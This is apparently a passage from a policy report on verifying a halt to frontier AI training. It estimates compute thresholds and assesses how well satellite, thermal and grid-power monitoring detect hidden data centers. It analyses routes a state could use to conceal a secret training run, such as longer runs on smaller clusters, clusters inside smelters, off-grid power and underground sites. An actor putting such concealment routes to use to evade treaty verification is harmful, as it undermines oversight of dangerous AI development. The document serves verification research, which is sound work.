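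Epoch AI measured these rates when many companies and universities could freely test ideas and publish some of them. A halt that also restricted research would probably slow progress, but there is no experience to show by how much. McCandlish expects that AI systems may speed up progress as they do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification.

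Commenters disagree about how bad this is for verification. backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on watching large clusters. The Plan A proposal, for example, would make new algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. If a smaller cluster is enough, that assumption fails sooner. Another commenter concluded that a pause under the plan could not last as long as its designers had expected.

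Nesov replied that it depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities require. He estimates that training Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that methods available since then cut the computing needed by about a factor of three. Repeating it would still take 10^26 FLOP, or 16,000 H100s for 180 days, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. That is a large purchase for a secret buyer. The disagreement is therefore less about the present than about how soon new methods will cut the requirement by another factor of three or ten.

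### Starting from published weights

A secret project can continue training a model whose weights are public instead of starting from scratch. How much this reduces the computation needed depends on how far the best of these open-weight models are behind the best closed ones, whose weights the developers keep private.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones, using scores that can be compared over time. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

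Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI found that the gap on its capabilities index has averaged four months since January. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in cyberattack and defence skills at six to seven months. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real gap larger.

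Closing the three-month gap between the published weights and the best public model could still take a lot of hardware. Training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 each year since 2010, according to Epoch AI. If algorithms contribute another factor of three, "effective compute", which counts both, grows about thirteenfold a year, or by a factor of 1.9 in 93 days. By this crude estimate, the published weights already represent about half of the training needed to match the best public model. If that model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the other half would take 23,000 H100s 180 days.

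The true saving could be smaller, because more pre-training does not always work well on a finished model. It could also be much larger if the project wanted only one skill, such as finding software flaws, and could get it through post-training. This is why the draft treaty sets the limit for further training of existing models at a tenth of the limit for new ones.

Another shortcut is distillation, in which a new model learns from the answers of a stronger one. The stronger model is already trained, and its answers can be better teaching material than ordinary text. A halt that permits inference leaves such models in use. Companies that run them can look for customers who collect answers on a large scale, but nobody can monitor use this way when a model runs on the user's own chips.

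### Why a halt favors longer runs

The tables so far assume a run of 180 days. A run four times as long needs a quarter of the chips, so a verifier has to consider how long a secret run might last. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu et al., 2022) argues that fast progress normally limits this length. A developer who starts a very long run commits to today's chips and methods, and a rival who starts later with better ones can overtake it.

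Their basic model has a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline, *T*. If the developer buys hardware and starts at time *S*, the computing it gets for each dollar is

*F*(*S*) = *H*₀ *e*^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*)

where *H*₀ is the computing per dollar and per year that hardware offers at time zero, and *g* is the rate at which it improves. Waiting makes the first factor larger and the second smaller. The derivative with respect to *S* is zero when *g*(*T* − *S*) = 1, so the best length for the run is 1/*g*. A developer planning a longer run would get more computing by waiting and starting later.

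The same reasoning covers improvements in algorithms and growth in spending. The rates add up:

longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ (hardware rate + software rate + spending rate)

Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so threefold growth gives ln 3, or 1.10. With rates from 2022, Sevilla and colleagues calculated a limit of 3.6 years if only hardware improves, 1.2 years if algorithms improve as well, and 6.5 months if spending also grows.

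Algorithms have since improved faster than they assumed. Spending is also rising quickly. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found that spending on computing has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. With a rate of 3.5, between the two, the limit today is about 4.5 months. A halt would slow all three kinds of growth. The right-hand column below uses invented rates to show the effect.

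| | Without a halt | During a halt (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, yearly factor (rate) | 3 (1.10) | 1.35 (0.30) |
| Hardware per dollar | 1.35 (0.30) | 1.1 (0.10) |
| Spending | 3.5 (1.25) | 1.1 (0.10) |
| Sum of rates | 2.65 | 0.50 |
| Longest worthwhile run | 4.5 months | 2 years |
| H100s for 10^26 FLOP | 21,000 | 4,000 |
| Power | 25 MW | 5 MW |

In this example, the halt makes a run worthwhile on a cluster less than a fifth as large. The verifier would have to look for a 5-megawatt site instead of a 25-megawatt one, even if algorithms and chips had not improved since the halt began. Any improvement would reduce the size further. A project that started two years into the halt, with algorithms that had improved by 35% a year, could match the original run over the following two years with about 2,200 H100s and 2.6 megawatts.

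The effect is smaller if developers can add chips during a run, because they can then spend new money as it arrives and growing budgets give them less reason to wait. Epoch AI's later update therefore leaves out spending and gets 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2). Leaving spending out of the right-hand column gives 2.5 years. The halt would still make runs 3.5 times as long and clusters smaller by the same factor.

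Developers may also not plan this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compared the model with the lengths of past runs. The runs fit within all of the model's upper limits except the shortest, but the data did not support its account of how researchers choose a run's length, and two of its assumptions were false. Companies also consider release dates and market share. Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and expected them to reach the model's limit around 2027. The formula is more useful for estimating whether a halt would favor longer or shorter runs than for predicting what a secret project would do.

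The formula omits some reasons for such a project to hurry. More chips would fail over two years, so the project would have to buy more replacements. Sevilla and colleagues mention that Meta, when training its OPT model, could not keep a cluster of 128 servers running for more than a day or two at a time. Informants and inspectors would also have more time to expose a longer run. If the chance of discovery were 3% each month, it would come to 13% over 4.5 months and 52% over two years. A smaller site would probably have a lower monthly risk, though, so a longer run could be safer or riskier for the cheat overall.

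## Satellite images of buildings, cooling equipment and heat

A training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s draws about 19 megawatts for half a year. Almost all of that electricity becomes heat, because chips do no mechanical work and store no energy, and the heat has to leave the building as fast as the power comes in. If it leaves as air 10°C warmer than the air outside, fans have to move about 1,600 cubic meters of air per second. Large data centers therefore usually have rows of cooling equipment on the roof or beside the walls, where satellites can photograph it.

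The research group Epoch AI uses such photographs to catalog AI data centers. Most of the owners make little effort to hide them. A verifier could use the same method to measure a suspicious building, but it is much less helpful for deciding which buildings are suspicious.

### From a news report to a chip count

The search usually begins with written sources. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news stories, other databases and social media posts among its leads. A *New York Times* article, for example, alerted the researchers to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Knowing that some were in Madison County, they searched satellite images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land. They then confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with those of a known Amazon data center in Indiana.

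Once the researchers have a location, they collect images of it over months or years. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent pictures with pixels ten meters across, which are good enough to date the clearing of land and the arrival of buildings. To identify equipment, the researchers buy images with pixels of about 30 centimeters. They look for three things that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory:

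- Cooling units, which look like rectangular boxes with fans on top.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, which stand in rows along the building.
- A substation, where power arrives from the grid. In the United States it is typically an open gray lot full of transformers and cables, but in China a building often covers it.

Permits add details that a photograph cannot show. American operators normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators. The application often gives the number and capacity of the generators, and sometimes includes blueprints.

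The next step is to estimate power from the cooling equipment. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity is closely related to the number and diameter of its fans and the floor area it covers. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × facility overhead

IT power is what the servers and network equipment can use. The cooling overhead exists because power supplies and lighting also produce heat. The facility overhead adds the electricity used for cooling and everything else. Epoch AI assumes a factor of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives about 1.3 as typical. A verifier who knows only the substation's capacity can estimate IT power by dividing facility power by 1.3.

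Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the server and network, gives the number of chips. Multiplying that number by the speed of one chip gives the computing capacity. The type of chip is usually a guess, because photographs don't show it. Epoch AI infers it from who owns the building and which chips the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

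The cooling step can be very accurate. At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit converts to 211.7 megawatts, an unusually close match. Going by product specifications, the calculation could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and in other cases the model's results fell between 77% and 118% of a reference figure. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

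But the researchers also used those reference figures to tune the model, so it may be less accurate on unfamiliar designs. Early on, they mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building that size.

### A worked example in Texas

OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, has eight nearly identical buildings, and the companies involved have disclosed a lot about it. Epoch AI compared figures for one building's facility power from six sources, including the cooling equipment, the chips and direct reports. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147, of which 103 megawatts is IT power. The ratio of facility power to IT power is 1.4 rather than 1.3, as one would expect at a site that uses air cooling, which is less efficient than evaporating water.

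Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the first building holds about 50,000 Nvidia B200 chips. That works out to 2.1 kilowatts of IT power and about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip. The outer columns below scale these figures in proportion to the lowest and highest power estimates.

| | Lowest source | Epoch AI's choice | Highest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power per building | 139 MW | 147 MW | 190 MW |
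| IT power per building | 97 MW | 103 MW | 133 MW |
| H100-equivalents per building | 120,000 | 127,000 | 164,000 |
| H100-equivalents, eight buildings | 960,000 | 1,020,000 | 1,320,000 |

This range hardly matters to a verifier, because at 40% utilization the whole site could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in three days on the lowest estimate and in just over two on the highest. An error of the same proportion matters much more at a site close to the agreed limit.

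In September, Oracle, which owns the chips, said that six buildings totaling 618 megawatts were ready, an average of 103 per building. This supports the figure but doesn't independently test the satellite method, because the site's developer, Crusoe, had already reported 103 megawatts per building.

The images were less reliable for showing when the chips began to work. The third and fourth buildings looked complete on March 24, 2026. Four weeks later, Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were operating, which covers only the first two buildings. The only visible hint was that fewer cars were parked outside the newer pair. Epoch AI extrapolated its date for the last two buildings, November 1, from how long the earlier ones took.

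### Checking what companies announce

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images with public statements about two other sites. The first is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the construction company Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data center in October 2024. Khazna said it had broken ground, and an image from the day before the announcement shows disturbed earth inside a new perimeter. An image from May, five months earlier, already showed two fenced construction yards there.

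Later announcements were less accurate. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image taken on April 3 shows that workers had not finished the foundations, and on August 22 the eastern end of the main building was still bare foundation. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". It had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and the images show that it could not have done so. By April it gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

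The second site is Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI built for about 200,000 chips. The local utility had published the capacities of two substations, 8 and 150 megawatts. An image from October 2025 shows a third substation about as large as the 150-megawatt one, which suggests a similar capacity. That agrees with the utility's plan to supply 300 megawatts in total. Epoch AI estimated 200 to 500 megawatts from the cooling equipment, a wide range that includes 300.

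Among these cases, Colossus is the closest example of outsiders catching a violation. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines there, but photographs from a hired airplane showed 35 in spring 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra ones, and the October satellite image shows 12. The outsiders knew exactly where to look, and they could legally fly over the site, which a rival state usually cannot do.

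### Huawei's data center in Horinger

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a harder case because the researchers had much less help from the owner. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a campus where Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has built nearly identical three-story buildings in three zones. They excluded the north zone because they found too few cooling towers there for modern AI servers, which tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average. Four finished buildings in the other two zones had dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power.

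They looked for small signs of activity to tell which buildings were running. One image shows what appears to be condensed vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have colored "ghosts" because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. By August 2026, three of the four buildings had shown such signs.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives those three buildings 170 megawatts of IT power. This is about 59% of the 286 megawatts above, partly because Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in the district that are occupied, which satellite images cannot show.

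The chips were harder to estimate than the power. Cottier and Bye inferred about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B from Huawei's sales over time, assuming a four-month delay before installation. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). Across that interval, the chips could perform between 2.2 × 10^26 and 8.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 180 days at 40% utilization. Nesov's guess for Claude Fable 5.0, 3 × 10^26 FLOP, is within this range. The images are therefore good evidence of a very large data center, but they are not enough to determine whether it could match that model's compute in half a year.

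The Federation of American Scientists cites the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. Epoch AI's later work has answered the objection about power, at least for capacity at large sites. Horinger suggests that Heim and Pilz were largely right about chips.

The type of chip also affects how visible a site is. Horinger, which uses Huawei chips, has about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power for each H100-equivalent, while Abilene, which uses newer Nvidia chips, has 0.8. At those rates, a secret cluster of 16,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 10^26 FLOP in 180 days, would need about 34 megawatts of IT power with the Huawei chips and 13 with the Nvidia ones. American export controls have made it harder for China to get the best Nvidia chips, so a hidden Chinese cluster would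 probably be larger and hotter than an American one with the same computing capacity.

### Heat seen from orbit

Ordinary photographs record sunlight reflected from the outside of a building, so they show construction better than use. Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, so they work at night and could show whether the cooling units at a finished building are warm.

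Pixel size has been the main limitation of thermal satellite images. Free thermal images from the American Landsat satellites have pixels about 100 meters across, larger than many buildings. The British company SatVu sells images with 3.5-meter pixels, small enough to distinguish a row of chillers from the roof around it. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises the images to investors as a way to see a data center start up, often days or weeks before the owner announces it.

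SatVu's claims go beyond its evidence. In January it offered around-the-clock monitoring "regardless of weather", but it had no working satellite at the time. Its first, HotSat-1, had operated only from June to December 2023, according to the European Space Agency's *About HotSat-1*. Its second, HotSat-2, did not launch until March 30, 2026. The World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite: HOTSAT-2* describes an orbit 512 kilometers high that crosses the equator around noon, so the satellite can image a given place only during brief passes.

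Water droplets and ice crystals in clouds absorb infrared radiation from the ground, so the satellite measures the temperature of the cloud top instead, as *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature* (2026) explains. Thin clouds make the ground look cooler than it is without hiding it completely. A verifier monitoring a cloudy region might wait weeks for a usable image.

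Another difficulty is that the heat from a bitcoin mine looks much the same as the heat from an AI data center. Bitcoin miners' computers also run day and night, but they are useless for training AI models. SatVu's own picture of a "data centre" in Rockdale, Texas, which Payload, a space industry news site, traces to HotSat-1, shows a bitcoin mine. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), the first release of pictures from HotSat-2, shows energy sites in Cuba, India and Australia. The satellite recorded activity at the Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. This result is promising for detecting that an industrial plant has started up, but it is a single case chosen by the seller, and SatVu has given no rate of successes or false alarms for data centers.

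Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for a steady temperature. Data centers may stay within a narrow range all day because the chips and the cooling run constantly, whereas an office building warms up and cools down. Many factories also run continuously, though, so a steady temperature would shorten a list of candidates but not confirm that any of them is a data center. Two sites with the same power use can also look quite different in infrared, depending on how they are cooled. Cooling towers remove much of the heat by evaporating water, and the vapor can leave at close to air temperature.

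Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a site is operating, but a drone needs permission to fly nearby. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging of data centers by satellite as a subject for future research. Wasil and colleagues' enthusiasm for using infrared to find concealed sites is therefore based more on physics than on trials.

Exhaust gases can also show that a site is operating if it burns its own fuel. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA satellite to measure pollution from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, xAI's larger site. Colossus 2's power demand was nearly one gigawatt, about fifty times that of the 19-megawatt site.

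Infrared images do not show what the chips are doing. A declared site that has stopped training but still runs models for customers would look as warm as before. The images would be more useful if a treaty required owners to switch chips off completely, because a building whose chips are off should be no warmer than an empty one.

### Measuring a known site and finding an unknown one

In all of these cases, the location was already public. Khazna issued a press release, the Memphis utility published a map, and construction at Horinger began with an official ceremony. The builders of a secret site would avoid such publicity, so a verifier relying on images would have to start without knowing the location.

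When Epoch AI's open catalog launched in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44%. It now covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and on December 3 Epoch AI estimated the catalog's share at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. If those 99 sites hold 46% of the total, there would be about 215 sites of the same average size worldwide, or more if the remaining chips are in smaller buildings. The earlier estimate of around 500 sites is probably too high, because it divided a count of 75 sites by a 15% share, which matches the catalog's coverage when it listed only 13 sites.

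The 46% coverage figure measures how far a small research group has got in listing sites that their owners mostly disclose. It is not the chance of discovering a hidden site. A hidden site would be harder to find, but a government would search with far more people and money.

Small sites are under-represented partly because Epoch AI looks for the largest ones first. Small sites are also less likely to appear in the news, and they can fit inside existing buildings that show none of the usual equipment. Epoch AI warns that many sites under 100 megawatts could be missing and that together they might hold a significant amount of computing. Large buildings can also be hard to identify. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside, although Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

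The researchers have less information about sites in China. The project began with American sites, where many local governments put permits online. Permit rules and publication vary widely elsewhere. Epoch AI now accepts smaller sites abroad to make the catalog more balanced. Cottier and Bye also searched broadly across China's main data center hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Their search is decent evidence about the largest sites in those hubs, but it provides little evidence about 20-megawatt buildings elsewhere.

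The detection gap below 100 megawatts is serious for a halt, because a 100-megawatt site running H100s could perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 180 days, more than Grok 3 needed. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about satellites. Citing earlier work, they put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Even with that limit, satellites would not reliably detect a training run as large as GPT-4's, which takes about 4 megawatts over 180 days.

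The two figures could both be right, because an analyst may well recognize a 10-megawatt data center after somebody points it out, yet miss it among thousands of similar roofs. The Federation of American Scientists thinks that even sites of 50 to 100 megawatts or more may be impossible to find from scratch with ordinary images, because the buildings can look too generic. Scher and Thiergart also expect data centers to be hard to distinguish from other industrial buildings in satellite images, and doubt that images can separate AI data centers from those that do ordinary computing.

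Searchers sometimes find data centers by chance. Epoch AI's researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's buildings in an Ohio business park. But they were already searching a place where data centers cluster, and they knew what these companies' buildings look like.

Software might one day do the searching. A program would need many labeled images for training and would have to distinguish data centers from factories, warehouses and cold stores. The Federation of American Scientists calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present" and reports no trial. Researchers could use the catalog to test a program by giving it images of whole regions, withholding the locations of the known sites, and counting how many it finds and how many other buildings it wrongly flags. Until somebody does this for several sizes of site, a verifier whose search finds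 nothing will have no measured probability that the search would have detected a site.

### What a state's own satellites could add

The cost of satellite images limits what outside researchers can do, but it would not stop a large state. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. China covers 9.6 million square kilometers, so one complete set of images would cost about $144 million at the lowest price. The best images would cost billions, but the leading powers have their own satellites. Identifying each building is harder than getting the images.

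Governments can also point their satellites at a site repeatedly, and radar satellites work through cloud and darkness. Governments' archived images may be even more useful, because analysts who become suspicious of a building years later can look back at pictures of its construction. These sometimes show foundations laid out for rows of racks, which are hidden once the roof is on.

A halt would make the search somewhat easier over time. A verifier could record every large building on the day the halt began, then concentrate on new construction and on new cooling equipment or power lines at old sites. This would not reveal a hidden data center already complete on that day, and a new one in an existing building might change little on the outside. Scher and Thiergart consider visual and infrared satellite monitoring highly feasible within a year, but they are judging whether the tools could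 be put to use and give no detection rate. The public record doesn't show how much better classified systems would perform.

### Underground sites

Satellite images reveal the least about underground sites. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider underground sites, and land-based sites disguised as other industrial facilities, likelier ways to evade a treaty than data centers on the seabed. This comparison is not evidence that anyone has built a secret underground data center.

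In other fields, intelligence agencies already try to detect underground construction. Scher and Thiergart list geophysical sensing, which looks for physical effects of digging and hidden spaces, as a way to make secret underground data centers less likely. They give no figure for how often it succeeds or how deep it reaches. Satellites can help mainly during construction, when a large excavation produces rock and soil that trucks must haul away. Mines and railway tunnels produce them too. Using an existing tunnel or bunker would require less digging.

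A 19-megawatt cluster under rock produces as much heat and needs as much electricity as it would on the surface. The rock absorbs some of the heat at first, but over a run of several months, air or water still has to carry most of it away.

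## Electricity use as evidence of a hidden data center

Most data centers get their electricity from the grid, where a utility meters and bills for it. Whether a verifier could find a hidden data center from its electricity use depends on the size of its load, and at least as much on whether the utility helps.

### What a verifier could measure

| Evidence | Who holds it | Available without the host state's consent? |
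|---|---|---|
| Customers' meter readings, including the daily shape of each load | The local utility | Only through espionage |
| Power flowing through substations and lines | The utility or grid operator | Only through espionage or the verifier's own sensors |
| New substations and transmission lines | Anyone with satellite images | Yes |
| Fuel, output and emissions of on-site generators | The operator, its fuel suppliers and regulators | Partly |
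| Fast disturbances on nearby lines | The utility, if its meters are fast enough | Only with a sensor on or near the line |

Large loads are visible because the grid divides power among lines of limited capacity. High-voltage transmission lines carry power from the plants, substations lower the voltage, and smaller lines called feeders take it to neighborhoods. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, a typical American feeder carries about 6.5 megawatts at its peak. A 2-megawatt cluster would use about a third of that. A 20-megawatt cluster would need a bigger connection than one ordinary feeder, and a 200-megawatt cluster would normally need its own substation and transmission line.

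Scher and colleagues point out that public satellite images show the power lines serving aluminum smelters and desalination plants. A builder could bury a line, but the digging would take a long time and would be visible in satellite images. They think it unlikely that any large data center gets its power through a buried line today.

Meter readings show both the size of a load and how it changes over the day. About 85% of American commercial meters record use every 15 minutes or every hour, so a utility can calculate the load factor, which is the average load divided by the peak. A business that closes at night typically has a load factor of about 0.5, while a cluster training day and night stays close to 1. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* found only six with a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month.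 If that share held for the roughly 492,000 American commercial buildings of that size, inspectors would have about 3,700 to check. But the sample was mostly university and public buildings, and factories that run around the clock also have flat loads.

A foreign verifier would need a way to get electricity data. Scher and colleagues expect states to share it more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the verifier obtain it through espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices. They also mention economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suspected that the growth was exaggerated.

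National or regional totals are too coarse to find one building. A 20-megawatt cluster uses 175 gigawatt-hours a year, or 0.3% of what the Canadian utility BC Hydro sold domestically in its 2013/14 financial year. In Great Britain, the uncertainty in annual grid losses alone is 0.15% to 0.3% of the electricity distributed.

### Sites that generate their own power

A site with its own generators may have no utility meter, but it needs fuel. Diesel generators producing 20 megawatts at 40% efficiency burn about 120,000 liters a day, or three or four tanker trucks' worth. A gas plant needs a pipeline, and the gas company knows how much it delivers. American power plant operators also report their output every month. From outside the country, a verifier might see the trucks or the pipeline's construction. Satellites can also measure exhaust, but the case described earlier involved a much larger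 source, the gas plant at Colossus 2, which supplies nearly a gigawatt.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid power a weakness of electricity monitoring at any size. They add that policies encouraging data centers to supply their own power may make on-site generators normal and therefore less suspicious. Scher and Thiergart also mention naval reactors. The United States has at least 100, each of which produces tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, emits no exhaust, and very rarely needs refueling. They think a state could secretly supply hundreds of megawatts to a group of scattered sites, though not easily.

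### Disturbances on nearby lines

When a cluster starts or stops, the load on the lines supplying it jumps. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* tested how small a jump could be detected, using recordings from the California Institute of Technology campus. Subtracting the readings of downstream meters from an upstream one removed most of the ordinary load and left noise of 3.6 to 5.3 kilowatts. A 26-kilowatt jump, about what 16 H100s and their cooling would cause, stood out against this noise even during the day. A 2-megawatt cluster would cause a jump almost 80 times as large.

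A jump in electricity use does not identify the machine behind it. The once-a-second rhythm of training is more specific, but Kimpson and colleagues need at least two readings a second to detect it, and billing meters are far too slow for that. False alarms are also a problem, since one a day on each of the roughly 200,000 American feeders would add up to six million a month. Line sensors are therefore more useful for examining a suspected site than for searching a country.

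### Why researchers disagree

Scher and colleagues compare the power use of a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips to that of a small city. Wasil and colleagues also expect energy monitoring to help, but warn that coarse measurements may detect only large violations.

Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful because they considered a smaller site. At the rated power of an H100 server, 5,000 chips need about 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes use. They judge this too small to be a useful sign of a secret data center. By the same calculation, 100,000 chips in one place would need about 130 megawatts.

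Aaron Scher co-wrote both works, and their judgments are compatible. The treaty draft rates power monitoring as very useful to foreign verifiers for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but does not rate it as useful for clusters of 1,000 or fewer. The 5,000-chip site is between those sizes, and could complete a training run as large as GPT-4's in about four months. Such a site will also become harder to notice as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt improves by a factor of 1.6 a year, so in two years a site with the same computing power would need 2.3 megawatts instead of 6 if it used new chips.

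*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* gives a far lower detection limit than either. It concludes that grid data can often reveal a cluster of about 25 kilowatts, less than a two-hundredth of the load that Scher and Thiergart dismissed. The limits differ mostly because of access. The paper assumes that a country is searching its own territory with meters it trusts, and its best results are for a cluster with its own meter. Scher and Thiergart assume that the host state is hiding the data center. The paper's assumptions fit a regulator enforcing a single-developer halt at home, while Scher and Thiergart's fit a government checking a rival.

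### Comparing a cluster with ordinary users

An H100 and its share of the server use about 1 kilowatt in practice. Cooling adds 30% to 110% to that, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. The paper assumes 60%, which brings the total to 1.6 kilowatts per chip. The earlier figure of 1.2 kilowatts assumed the low overheads of a large, efficient data center. The average American household uses about 1.2 kilowatts.

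| Load | H100s, at 1.6 kW each | US homes | Ordinary users of similar size | US sites at least this large | US sites at least five times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 MW | 1,250 | 1,700 | Large hospitals, cold-storage warehouses | 9,000 | 1,300 |
| 20 MW | 12,500 | 17,000 | Paper mills, chemical plants, large campuses | 550 | 80 |
| 200 MW | 125,000 | 170,000 | Aluminum smelters, refineries, steel mills | 35 | A handful |
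| 1,000 MW | 625,000 | 830,000 | About a sixth of New York City | A handful | None |

The site counts are rough and leave out data centers and cryptocurrency mines. They come from a curve through three figures: about 21,000 American sites averaging over 1 megawatt, 700 over 16 megawatts and 50 over 150 megawatts. Two of these figures are implied by the inspection numbers in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. The last row extends the curve beyond the data. China uses more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has more heavy industry, so its counts would be higher.

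If a hidden data center drew 200 megawatts, a verifier with access could visit every candidate site. At 20 megawatts, that would still be possible, but the candidates would also include data centers that do ordinary computing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably misses many in China. They conclude that a utility would notice a continuous 10-megawatt load but could not tell from its size that it was used for AI. They expect a 1-megawatt load to blend in with those of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

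Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match to data centers in electricity use, as they are in infrared images. The US government has identified 137 American mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts. The largest has a capacity of about 500 megawatts. Power meter readings can't show whether a site holds mining machines or AI chips, but an inspector could tell them apart by looking at them.

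### Clusters inside heavy industry

An aluminum smelter can draw hundreds of megawatts around the clock through its own transmission line. If the owner replaced the smelting equipment with chips, the site could use the same amount of power, and the line would look the same from above. Scher and colleagues therefore propose sending inspectors to all aluminum smelters to check that none has become a data center. They would also investigate desalination plants and other sites with very high or unusual power use, and expect this work to be under way by the tenth day of the agreement.

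A smaller cluster inside a working plant is harder to notice. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* assumes that the plant must use at least five times as much electricity as the cluster, because a cluster using a larger share of the plant's power would attract attention. Nobody has tested that figure at real plants. Under this assumption, about fifty plants in the United States could hide a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which draws 32 megawatts. All of them are in industries that keep detailed records, and about half generate their own electricity. Fewer than a thousand plants could hide a cluster of 2,048 chips, which draws 3.3 megawatts.

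Production records help narrow the list. Smelters use roughly 14 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne of aluminum, so a plant drawing 200 megawatts should make about 125,000 tonnes a year. If 20 of those megawatts went to chips, the plant would make about 12,500 tonnes less. But smelters' electricity use varies by around 1 megawatt-hour per tonne in either direction, or 7%, so a 10% shortfall might just mean the plant is old. An inspection would settle the question if inspectors could see the whole site.

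### Hidden loads that utilities have found

Utilities have experience with this kind of search because cannabis growers and cryptocurrency miners often steal electricity or pay household prices for business use. The best-documented case is in British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Police records suggest that each farm used 20 to 32 kilowatts for lighting, which implies 3,000 to 4,800 farms. From 2006 to 2010, BC Hydro recorded only 430 to 594 thefts a year, so it was probably catching about a tenth of the farms each year.

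BC Hydro then installed smart meters and began comparing the power entering each feeder with the total on the customers' meters below it. Any gap beyond the expected losses in the wires was electricity that nobody had paid for. Theft fell by more than 80%, according to the company, but much of the fall came before the comparisons began. The comparisons also cannot detect a load whose electricity is metered and paid for, because it adds the same amount to both totals.

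*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* collects similar cases involving cryptocurrency:

| Place | What the authorities found | Size | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irkutsk, Russia | Over 1,000 home mines in 2021 | Unknown | Officials describe looking for rising use and changed load patterns |
| Dagestan, Russia | About 900 machines in one district | 3.2 MW in total | Engineers cut the internet in two villages and measured the drop in load |
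| Makhachkala, Russia | 620 machines in an underground garage | Unknown | Residents complained about unstable voltage |
| Malaysia | 14,489 premises in 2020–2025 | Unknown | Demand spikes, signs of tampering, meters on transformers |
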